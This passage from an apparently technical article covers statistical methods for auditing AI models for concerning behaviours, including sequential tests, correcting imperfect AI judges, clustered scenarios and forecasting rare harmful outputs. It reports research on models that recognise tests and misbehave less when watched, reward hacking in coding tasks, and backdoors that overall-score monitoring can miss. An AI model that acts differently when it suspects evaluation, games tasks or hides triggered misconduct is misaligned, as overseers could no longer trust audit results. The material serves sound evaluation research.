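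The auditor can also repeat the elimination several times. *Distilled Sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2010) analyses a procedure that measures every candidate crudely, drops those with negative readings, which include about half of the candidates with no real effect, and spends the next part of the budget on the rest. As the number of candidates increases, even sampling finds the real effects reliably only if their size grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number, whereas with repeated elimination any growth is enough, however slow. These results assume normally distributed noise and a very long list of candidates. In the example audit, a single round eliminates 90% of the benign behaviours, so further rounds would help less.

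### Which behaviours deserve a follow-up

The two-stage design retests every behaviour with at least one hit, but whether that is sensible depends on what a miss would cost. Let c be the cost of following up a behaviour that turns out to be benign, and C the cost of missing a concerning one. If the behaviour has a probability p of being concerning, following it up wastes (1 − p) × c on average, and ignoring it costs p × C. Following up is better when

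p > c / (c + C).

Statisticians use this rule in other fields that test many hypotheses. *Reliably determining which genes have a high posterior probability of differential expression* derives it for gene studies, with separate penalties for false discoveries and missed ones. *Bayesian graphical compositional regression for microbiome data* (2017) uses an equivalent threshold to decide which differences between groups of bacteria to report.

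If missing a concerning behaviour is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, a behaviour is worth following up when its probability of being concerning exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. That includes behaviours with one hit in ten samples, which have a 13% probability, but not those with no hits, which have a 0.6% probability. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and even behaviours with no hits are worth sampling further.

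At $20 per session, the earlier estimate for a long agent task, 50 fresh samples cost $1,000. Following up a single hit is worthwhile if missing a concerning behaviour would cost more than about $6,500. Following up a behaviour with no hits is worthwhile only if a miss would cost more than about $160,000. Missing hidden sabotage in a widely used model could easily cost more than that, whereas missing a tendency to flatter probably wouldn't. The auditor should therefore set the threshold for following up separately for each kind of behaviour.

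The rule also depends on how common concerning behaviours are. If the list contained only 10 of them instead of 100, a behaviour with one hit would have just a 1.5% probability of being concerning, and a cost ratio of 20 would no longer justify retesting it. But in a group where half of the behaviours are concerning, even a behaviour with no hits has an 11% probability of being concerning and is worth retesting at that ratio.

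### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A two-stage audit draws all 50 fresh samples even if the first five are hits. A sequential test instead lets the auditor check the evidence after every sample and stop once it is strong enough. E-values allow this because they stay valid no matter when the auditor stops.

In the example, the auditor can place the earlier bet on a 20% propensity for each behaviour, starting with $1 and multiplying it by 20 for each hit and by about 0.81 for each sample without one. Suppose the auditor drops a behaviour when the money falls below 12 cents and flags it when the money reaches $2,000. The auditor then drops a behaviour if the first ten samples contain no hits, and flags it if three hits come within the first nine samples or four within the first 24. This is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed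 in the 1940s.

A benign behaviour uses about 12 samples on average and a concerning one about 17. The whole audit uses about 24,300 samples and produces 88 true flags and 0.3 false ones. That is almost the same result as the two-stage design gives, with 28% fewer samples.

The observed rates are still inflated, because the auditor tends to stop just after a run of hits. Flagged concerning behaviours have an average observed rate of about 29%. Drawing 50 fresh samples of each to measure its rate would bring the total to about 28,700, still fewer than the two-stage design uses. But the bet works best when concerning behaviours have propensities near 20%, and the auditor must wait for each result before deciding on the next sample. The two-stage audit requires only two large batches, and a developer can run the samples within each batch in parallel.

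Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used sequential betting to check whether a model has changed since an earlier evaluation. Their test sends each prompt to the old and new versions and scores both replies from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. If b is the old version's score and b′ the new version's, the test multiplies the auditor's money by

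(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where φ is a small neural network trained only on the results of earlier prompts. If the two versions behave alike, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the auditor can't expect to make money. The test reports a change when $1 has grown to $20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. The number ε is a tolerance. Raising it makes every bet less favourable, so that small differences no longer trigger an alarm.

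Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open-weight models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. When a model had not changed, false alarms stayed below 5% for all three models. In a comparison of translation quality between two models, about 100 samples were enough to detect a difference in nearly every run, but one model was much better than the other.

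Richter and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on tasks unrelated to toxicity and found that its toxicity rose. One of these versions became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less, so developers have good reason to recheck behaviours that an update wasn't meant to affect. The test can miss a backdoor, meaning misconduct that appears only after a rare trigger, because a backdoor hardly changes the overall scores. How to set the tolerance for several behaviours at once is still an open question. Richter and colleagues suggest using the test as a quick screen before a fuller evaluation.

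### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Some audits need an accurate estimate of a rate more than a decision about whether to flag. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling when a Bayesian interval becomes narrow enough. It uses 97% intervals by default, and in the main experiments it stopped at a width of 5 percentage points. Checking the interval repeatedly doesn't invalidate it if the prior was fixed in advance, because the updated distribution depends only on the prior and the data.

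Pilditch tested optstop on nine combinations of benchmark, model and scoring method, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. Optstop needed 57% to 97% fewer trials than planned, and its final scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

Stopping early is riskier when a behaviour is rare, because a short run of zeros can make the estimate look precise. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop. None of the nine main experiments had a rate low enough to trigger this rule, so Pilditch tested it separately. Narrow intervals can still miss the true value. In another simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained it only about 80% of the time.

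Narrowing the interval for a single behaviour to 5 percentage points takes far more samples than most audits can collect. With a uniform prior, a behaviour with no hits needs about 80 samples, or about 400 with the extra caution for rare behaviours. One with a propensity of 20% needs about 1,200. Stopping at a target precision suits averages over a whole benchmark or a large group of behaviours. To sort a long list into benign and concerning, the auditor should stop sampling each behaviour once the evidence is strong enough to classify it. A behaviour with eight hits in ten samples clearly belongs on the flagged list, even though its propensity could be anywhere from about 50% to 94%.

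### Sending each sample where it helps most

Bandit methods use the results so far to choose where to draw each sample. The name comes from a gambler deciding which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") to play next. In an audit, each behaviour or prompt corresponds to a machine, and the reward is information.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to estimate how many prompts on a benchmark have a success rate above some threshold. If γ is the current probability that a prompt's rate is below the threshold, the prompt contributes γ(1 − γ) to the variance of that count. This contribution is largest when γ is 50%. The method next samples the prompt for which one more sample is expected to reduce this contribution the most.

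On two benchmarks of agent tasks, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer samples than cycling through the prompts in order, and on a comparison of two chatbots it needed over 50% fewer. It gave no real advantage in counting how many of 100 harmful prompts a model refuses more than 95% of the time. The model refused most of them at about that rate or higher, so the method kept sampling those prompts to confirm that they were above the threshold. When the threshold was 80% or lower, it classified them quickly and needed 54% to 84% fewer samples. An auditor who wants to separate propensities of 1% and 20% should therefore set the threshold well away from both, perhaps at 10%.

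The prior matters as much as the threshold. Under a uniform prior, a behaviour with no hits in ten samples has a 31% chance of having a propensity above 10%, and one with a single hit has a 70% chance. The method would then sample the 1,729 behaviours with no hits first, because another sample of one of them would reduce the variance slightly more than another sample of a behaviour with a hit. With the Beta prior fitted to the whole list, the chances fall to about 1% and 18%, and the uncertainty per behaviour is greatest for those that have already had a hit. Adaptive sampling could waste most of its samples if the prior does not reflect how rare misconduct is.

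Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, studied a problem with the same structure as the example audit, in which a few of n candidates exceed a known baseline. Their algorithm repeatedly samples the unflagged candidate with the highest plausible rate, given its results so far, and applies a strict form of BH after every sample. If k candidates exceed the baseline by at least Δ, the number of samples needed to find most of them is roughly proportional to n/Δ². Sampling all candidates equally requires about n × log(n/k)/Δ². With 2,000 behaviours, 100 of them concerning, the logarithm is 3, which suggests a threefold saving, ignoring constants. The sequential betting design comes close to this saving, using 24,300 samples where equal sampling uses 62,000.

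Adaptive sampling makes the p-values depend on each other, so Jamieson and Jain have to run BH at a much stricter level, which their formula sets at 0.27% for a 10% FDR. In *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing*, Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2021) proved that eBH needs no such adjustment, because it keeps the FDR below its target whatever rule chooses the next sample or decides when to stop, even if several teams share the work. Xu and colleagues also note that adaptive sampling biases the average result for each candidate, which is another reason to measure the rates of flagged behaviours on fresh samples.

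An auditor cannot establish with any adaptive method that the search is complete. As Jamieson and Jain point out, a candidate might exceed the baseline by an amount too small for any finite number of samples to reveal. The auditor can conclude only, at a stated level of confidence, that any concerning behaviour missing from the list has a propensity within a certain distance of the harmless level. That distance shrinks only as the behaviours with no hits receive more samples.

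## What if the noise comes from the judge or the scenarios?

In the example audit so far, the judge never errs and the samples are independent. Neither assumption holds in real audits, and dropping either one can raise the number of false flags under the two-hit rule from 8 to about 50 or 60.

### A judge that is right 98% of the time

Suppose the judge catches 90% of the transcripts in which the model misbehaves (its sensitivity) and wrongly scores 2% of the clean ones as hits (its false-positive rate). A benign behaviour, with a propensity of 1%, then produces a hit in

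0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9%

of samples, and a concerning one in 19.6%. The chance that a benign behaviour gets two or more hits in ten rises from 0.4% to 3.2%. The two-hit rule now raises 61 false flags and 61 true ones, so half of all flags are false.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) does not protect against the judge's mistakes. At a 10% target, BH flags behaviours with two hits only if at least 86 behaviours have two or more. The judge's mistakes raise that number from about 70 to about 122, so BH lowers its threshold from three hits to two, and its false discovery rate is 50% instead of 10%.

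Collecting more samples makes this worse, because the benign behaviours now appear to occur 2.9% of the time, above the 1% null. With 1,000 samples of each, BH would flag more than 99% of the benign behaviours.

When misconduct is rare, overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge is good enough. The judge in this example classifies 97.8% of transcripts correctly, but a judge that never reported a hit would classify 98.05% correctly. Real judges are often less accurate. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models uphold research integrity, two AI judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 91% of responses.

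When misconduct is rare, the judge's false-positive rate matters most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. If that share is 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. Pinterest therefore tunes its AI judge mainly to avoid false positives.

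Other judges err mostly by missing violations. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of the four AI judges missed more violations than they wrongly flagged. Without worked examples in its prompt, one of these three missed at least fourteen for every one it wrongly flagged. The fourth judge wrongly flagged more than it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that caught only about 20% of the known kinds of defect. With that sensitivity, a concerning behaviour in the example would produce a hit in only 4% of samples, and the two-hit rule would find 6 of the 100.

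Error rates can also vary between behaviours. Suppose the judge's false-positive rate averaged 2% because it was 20% on a tenth of the benign behaviours, perhaps those with vague definitions, and zero on the rest. Those 190 behaviours would look just like concerning ones, and the two-hit rule would raise about 128 false flags, which no correction based on the average error rate could remove.

### Correcting the threshold and the rate

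If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, the simplest repair is to change the null hypothesis. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) replaces the harmless rate α with

f + (r − f) × α,

where r is the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. In the example this gives 2.9%, the rate at which benign behaviours now produce hits. BH with a 10% target then nearly always requires four hits and finds 11 of the concerning behaviours, compared with 32 under a perfect judge. More samples help again after this change. With 30 per behaviour, BH finds about 73, with 3 false flags.

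To estimate a propensity, the auditor can solve the same equation for the true rate θ. If p is the rate the judge reports, then

θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. Applied to the benign behaviours as a group, it gives (2.9% − 2%)/88%, or 1%, as it should. It works badly on a single behaviour with ten samples. Two hits give an estimate of 20.5%, one hit gives 9.1%, and no hits gives −2.3%. About 75% of benign behaviours get no hits. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, which avoids impossible values but biases the average upwards.

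The error rates also have to come from somewhere, usually from transcripts that people have labelled. If m₀ of these are clean and m₁ show the behaviour, the variance of the corrected estimate from n samples is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)².

When θ is small, the middle term often dominates. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which an earlier study had estimated from only 32 uninfected people. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) points out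 that ignoring such uncertainty makes the corrected intervals too narrow.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes it. They also recommend first labelling about ten clean transcripts and ten that show misconduct, then using this pilot set to choose how many more of each to label. The best mix for the example audit's average rate, according to the variance formula, is more than 20 clean transcripts for each one that shows misconduct.

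The correction fails when r is close to f, because it then divides by nearly zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting r − f and checking that it is similar for each model being compared. In one of his tests, an AI judge marked biology answers from two models, and r − f was 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for the other. For that subject, a correction that used the same error rates for both models could rank them in the wrong order with high confidence.

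### What to do with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average without estimating the two error rates separately. People label a random subset of the audit's transcripts, and the auditor subtracts the judge's average error on that subset from the judge's average score on the rest. In the example, the judge flags 3.7% of all transcripts for misconduct. If the judge's rate on the labelled subset is 1.8 percentage points higher than the human rate, the corrected estimate is 1.9%.

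A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge's scores a weight λ:

θ = human rate on the subset + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the subset).

A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the best λ, and prove that in large samples ordinary PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. Their formulas give these results for the example audit if people label 500 of the 20,000 transcripts:

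| Estimate of the average rate (truth: 1.95%) | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 0.13, but 1.8 points too high |
| Human labels alone | 0.62 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.75 |
| PPI | 0.67 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.46) | 0.48 |

When misconduct is this rare, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI both give less precise estimates than the 500 human labels alone. Only the tuned version of PPI gains precision from the judge's scores.

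PPI needs labels drawn at random from the transcripts under study. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen can use labels from elsewhere if the judge's errors depend only on whether the misconduct occurred. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge's errors also depended on which model wrote the answer. Small labelled sets are a problem for any method. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected a comparison using 48 labelled rows for each of two conditions, and the interval for the difference ran from −15 to +20 points.

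Arawjo's software, evalstats (September 2026), applies PPI++ to nine common statistical tests. It requires at least 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends 30. Its main comparison function also needs at least 50 judged items. People must choose the items to label at random, and must not use the same items to improve the judge's prompt. If c is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, then N_lab labels among N items are worth about

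N_lab / (1 − c² × (1 − N_lab/N))

labels without a judge. Arawjo advises using a judge only if c² is at least 0.2, and preferably 0.4 or more. The judge in the example has a c² of 0.41, so 500 labels are worth about 840.

In one demonstration, Arawjo averaged the scores that six AI judges gave to 860 student essays on four topics. The judges' agreement with human raters was "substantial" by the usual standard. A test on the uncorrected scores showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). With 30 labels per topic, the corrected test also showed none (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the labelling 300 times with different random essays, the corrected test gave a false positive 5% of the time, as intended.

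Using six judges did not help because they shared a bias. If three judges each had a 2% false-positive rate and erred independently, a majority vote would reduce the rate to 0.12%, but it would stay at 2% if they all made the same mistakes.

The UK AI Security Institute instead models the judges' errors explicitly. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) fits a regression in which each score depends on who graded the answer, which model wrote it, and other features such as its length. A judge that is equally harsh to every model shifts all the scores together, so the differences between models stay the same on the regression's scale. A judge that favours some models does distort the comparison, and a separate term for each pairing of judge and model shows whether this is happening. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* mentions evidence that judges give higher grades to models from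 their own family. The examples in *Skewed Score* all use simulated data, so they show how to fit the regression but not how large these biases usually are.

These methods suit averages over the whole list or large groups, but they can't correct 2,000 separate behaviours, because thirty labels for each would be 60,000 labels, three times the number of transcripts in the audit. To decide which behaviours to flag, people should read the hits. About 122 behaviours have at least two hits, for a total of about 295. If people read those transcripts and keep only behaviours with at least two confirmed hits, the audit ends with 56 true flags and 7 false ones, close to the result with a perfect judge. Reading hits can't recover misconduct that the judge missed, so the auditor still needs a random sample of the other transcripts to estimate how much it missed.

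### How many independent runs are ten runs?

Runs that share a scenario are not independent. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of one scenario. If the auditor runs each scenario v times, the variance of the average is larger than for independent runs by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (v − 1) × ρ.

With two scenarios run five times each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the ten runs give about as much information as 3.3 independent runs.

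The next table shows how this affects the two-hit rule when the judge is again perfect and the propensities of individual scenarios follow a Beta distribution with the same averages as before, 1% and 20%.

| Scenarios × runs | Equivalent independent runs | True flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 1 | 10 | 62 | 8 |
| 5 × 2 | 6.7 | 59 | 49 |
| 2 × 5 | 3.3 | 47 | 49 |

Even two runs per scenario raise the number of false flags sixfold. If a scenario produces a hit in one run, it has about a 50% chance of doing so in the next, so two hits are much weaker evidence than the binomial formula implies. The false flags are wrong about the behaviour in general but often right about one scenario, where the model misbehaves about half the time or more. An auditor could report that narrower finding and require hits in two different scenarios before making the general claim. With five scenarios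 run twice each, this requirement leaves 4 false flags and 43 true ones.

The standard remedy for an average rate is to use clustered standard errors. If every scenario has the same number of runs, the auditor averages the runs within each scenario and calculates the uncertainty from the spread of those averages. This requires many scenarios. Two averages are too few to estimate a spread, and if neither scenario produces a hit, the estimated uncertainty is zero.

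*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much more test scores vary when the problems come from few sources. Each test had 100 mathematics problems built from templates, which are questions with replaceable names and numbers. When each problem came from a different template, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from test to test. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which accounts for clustering, raised this to only 85%.

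Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results and using it to plan the next test. A pilot study with different questions predicted that concentrating the problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. The simple design effect predicted only 2.77, because it ignores that drawing many different templates from a limited pool makes the comparison test unusually precise. Clustering matters less when the sources are more varied. Forty programming tasks from two software projects gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random. Results from ten earlier AI systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new system.

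Auditors could estimate ρ in the same way from an earlier audit with repeated runs. Running each scenario once is usually the best use of a fixed number of runs, but without repeats auditors can't separate variation between scenarios from variation between runs of the same scenario. In Anthropic's audits, the two runs of a scenario use different auditor models, so a difference between them could come from chance or from the change of auditor model.

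### The auditor model and its instructions

The choice of auditor can change scores substantially. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test two target models for reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. They ran each combination of auditor and target 20 times and scored the results from 1 to 10. The target Grok 4.5 averaged 1.7 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor and 4.8 with Grok 4.5 as the auditor.

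The auditor's instructions had even larger effects. Giving the Grok auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the same target's average from 4.8 to 1.3. Giving it transcripts of the target on a related benchmark and the benchmark's abstract instead raised the average to 9.1. The abstract alone produced most of this increase. The transcripts no longer had a clear effect when the scenarios for the same behaviour were worded differently. Slater and colleagues advise trying several auditor models in a pilot before a full audit.

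More runs with the same auditors would not average out these differences. If an audit uses A auditor models, S scenarios and N runs in total, the variance of its average is roughly

σ²(auditors)/A + σ²(scenarios)/S + σ²(runs)/N.

Suppose switching auditors typically moves the measured rate by 5 percentage points. With two auditors, the first term alone gives a standard error of 3.5 points, whether the audit has 400 sessions or 4,000. A published interval that accounts only for variation between sessions omits this error. It may still be adequate for comparing targets tested by the same auditors, unless the auditors affect the targets differently. In the sycophancy tests with the codebase, Grok 4.5 averaged slightly higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash with the GPT-5.6 auditor (5.0 against 4.1) but much lower with the Grok auditor (2.8 against 6.5).

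### When the model recognises the test

An error that pushes every run in the same direction is a bias, and no number of runs, scenarios or auditors will average it out. One possible source is a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them. If it recognises a share a of the test runs, the measured rate is

(1 − a) × (rate when it suspects nothing) + a × (rate when it recognises a test).

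Suppose a concerning behaviour occurs 20% of the time when the model does not suspect a test and 2% of the time when it recognises one. If it recognises half of the tests, the audit measures 11%, and the chance that the two-hit rule flags the behaviour falls from 62% to 30%. Test recognition also distorts comparisons between versions. If one version recognised 20% of tests and the next recognised 60%, the measured rate would fall from 16.4% to 9.2%, even if behaviour in real use had not changed.

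Experiments confirm that recognising a test can change results. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The note reduced the measured bias of almost every model tested, much as a similar line reduced cheating in peralice's honeypot. The paper argues that the models could not already have been treating the original prompts as tests, since the note would then have changed nothing. This argument rules out certainty, but the models may still have suspected a test. An auditor also cannot assume that measured rates are too low, since the models in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison behaved worse in evaluations than in real use.

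*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two ways to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Auditors can count how often the model says, unprompted, that it is being tested, or they can ask it to tell test transcripts from real ones. The first method misses suspicions that the model doesn't express, and the second measures what the model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it notices during a task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

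More realistic tests reduce the bias. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47%. Some cues cannot be removed, because a scenario about sabotage has to give the model an opportunity for sabotage, which may itself look suspicious.

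Human labels can correct a judge's bias, but they can't correct this one. A person reading a transcript can tell only whether the model misbehaved in the test, not whether it would have done so in real use. Estimating this bias requires transcripts from comparable real situations, and there may be hardly any for the rarest and most serious behaviours.

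## What does it show when a behaviour never appears?

In the example audit, about 1,729 of the 2,000 behaviours produce no hits. Finding no hits puts an upper limit on a behaviour's propensity that depends on the number of samples. With no hits in ten samples, the propensity could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### The upper limit after no hits

If a behaviour has propensity p, the chance of no hits in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises, and the upper limit is the value of p at which it reaches 5%. Any higher propensity would produce at least one hit more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

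p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 25.9% for ten samples. The Clopper–Pearson interval given earlier for no hits runs to 31% because it reserves half of the 5% for errors at the lower end. After no hits the lower end is always zero, so an auditor who wants only an upper limit can use the full 5% there.

For larger samples, the limit is roughly 3/n, a well-known shortcut called the rule of three. Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3.

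| Clean samples | Exact limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

The rule always overestimates, by 16% with 10 samples and 5% with 30. Medical researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

The upper limit is a worst case and a poor estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects found only after a drug goes on sale, and that this can make those side effects look more common than they are. In the example audit, a behaviour with no hits has an upper limit of 26%, but the two-group model's estimate is 1.1%.

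*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers of a clean result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. In an audit, that depends partly on the judge. If the judge catches only 20% of real cases, a behaviour that occurred in all ten runs would still produce no hits 11% of the time, so ten clean samples cannot rule out any rate of the behaviour at 95% confidence. Repeating scenarios also weakens the result. If the ten runs came from five scenarios, and two runs of the same scenario always agreed, the auditor would have five independent samples and, even with a judge that missed nothing, could rule out only rates above 45%.

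### One behaviour or 2,000

When an audit covers a long list of behaviours, some of its 95% limits will probably be wrong. If 100 behaviours each had a propensity of 30%, about three would show no hits, and the auditor would wrongly report that the propensities of those three were below 26%.

An auditor who wants all 2,000 limits to hold together with 95% confidence can use Bonferroni's correction, which divides the 5% by 2,000. The limit after ten clean samples is then 1 − 0.000025^(1/10), or 65%. For a larger number n of clean samples, it is about 10.6/n, so each behaviour needs about 3.5 times as many samples as it would if tested alone. Getting the limit down to 1% takes 299 clean samples for a single behaviour, but 1,055 per behaviour if all 2,000 limits must hold together, or about 2.1 million in total.

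As a group, the behaviours with no hits are much safer than these limits suggest, since only about 11 of the 1,729 are concerning.

If all 20,000 samples are clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/20,000, or 0.015%, on the average propensity across the behaviours. Individual behaviours could be much more common. The chance of a completely clean audit is the product of (1 − p)^10 over all the behaviours, which is at most e^(−10 × the sum of the propensities). For this to be at least 5%, the propensities can add up to no more than about 0.3, or an average of 0.015% across the 2,000 behaviours. But if 1,999 of them had a propensity of zero and the last had one of 26%, the audit would still be clean about 5% of the time. The limit for any single behaviour is therefore about 26%, because the other 19,990 samples don't test for it.

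If an audit finds no hits for any behaviour, the 26% limit holds for all of them at once without a correction, because any behaviour with a rate above 26% would have produced a hit at least 95% of the time. The 65% limit is for the usual case, in which the auditor picks out the clean behaviours from a list that also has hits.

### Rare in testing, common in use

An audit needs 2,995 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. With ten samples the chance is 1%, yet the behaviour would occur about 1,000 times in a million uses. Testing all 2,000 behaviours this thoroughly would take 6 million samples, 300 times the size of the example audit. At $20 per session, that would cost $120 million.

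A small test can miss behaviour that repeated sampling reveals. Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of them got at least one harmful answer.

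Developers can test on a larger scale by reusing real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI removes the old model's last reply from past ChatGPT conversations and has the new model write a new one. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Even so, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

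### Forecasting from near misses

An auditor who can't observe a rare failure may still be able to measure how close the model comes to it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no result for each query with the probability that the query produces the behaviour, called the elicitation probability. This probability can differ between queries even when it is far below 1%, so a test with no failures can still provide information about which queries are most likely to produce the behaviour and how quickly the probability rises among the riskiest ones.

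Their forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record. It has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a higher score.
3. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the score of the worst query among n.

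Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−4 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, or to 0.75 times its size. A straight line on this scale means that the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast exponent is 2.25 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.69 for the worst in 100,000. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%.

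Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and the base models behind them. In most tests they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a model can compute that without generating any text.

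For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of just the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

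A few very bad forecasts account for much of the average error of 1.7, which is a factor of 50. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. For safety, a forecast that is too low is the worse mistake. The method also worked on a milder problem, forecasting the highest probability, over a large set of system prompts, that a model would choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question.

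The method works only if the line stays straight well beyond the data and the test queries come from the same distribution as real queries. Jones and colleagues met the second condition by drawing both sets from the same pool. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones takes six.

### Later tests of the forecast

Real user prompts are a harder test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of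 about 60.

The forecast can be wrong for three reasons. Random noise in the top scores tends to make it slightly too high, and a curved tail can make it too high or too low. The most worrying error comes from rare kinds of query. If one kind is common enough to turn up among the real queries but too rare to appear in the test, the line is fitted only to the other kinds, and the forecast can be far too low. This may be why the original results looked better. One model following one instruction wrote all the queries for a substance, so they were probably much alike.

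Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and 60, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. But they acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

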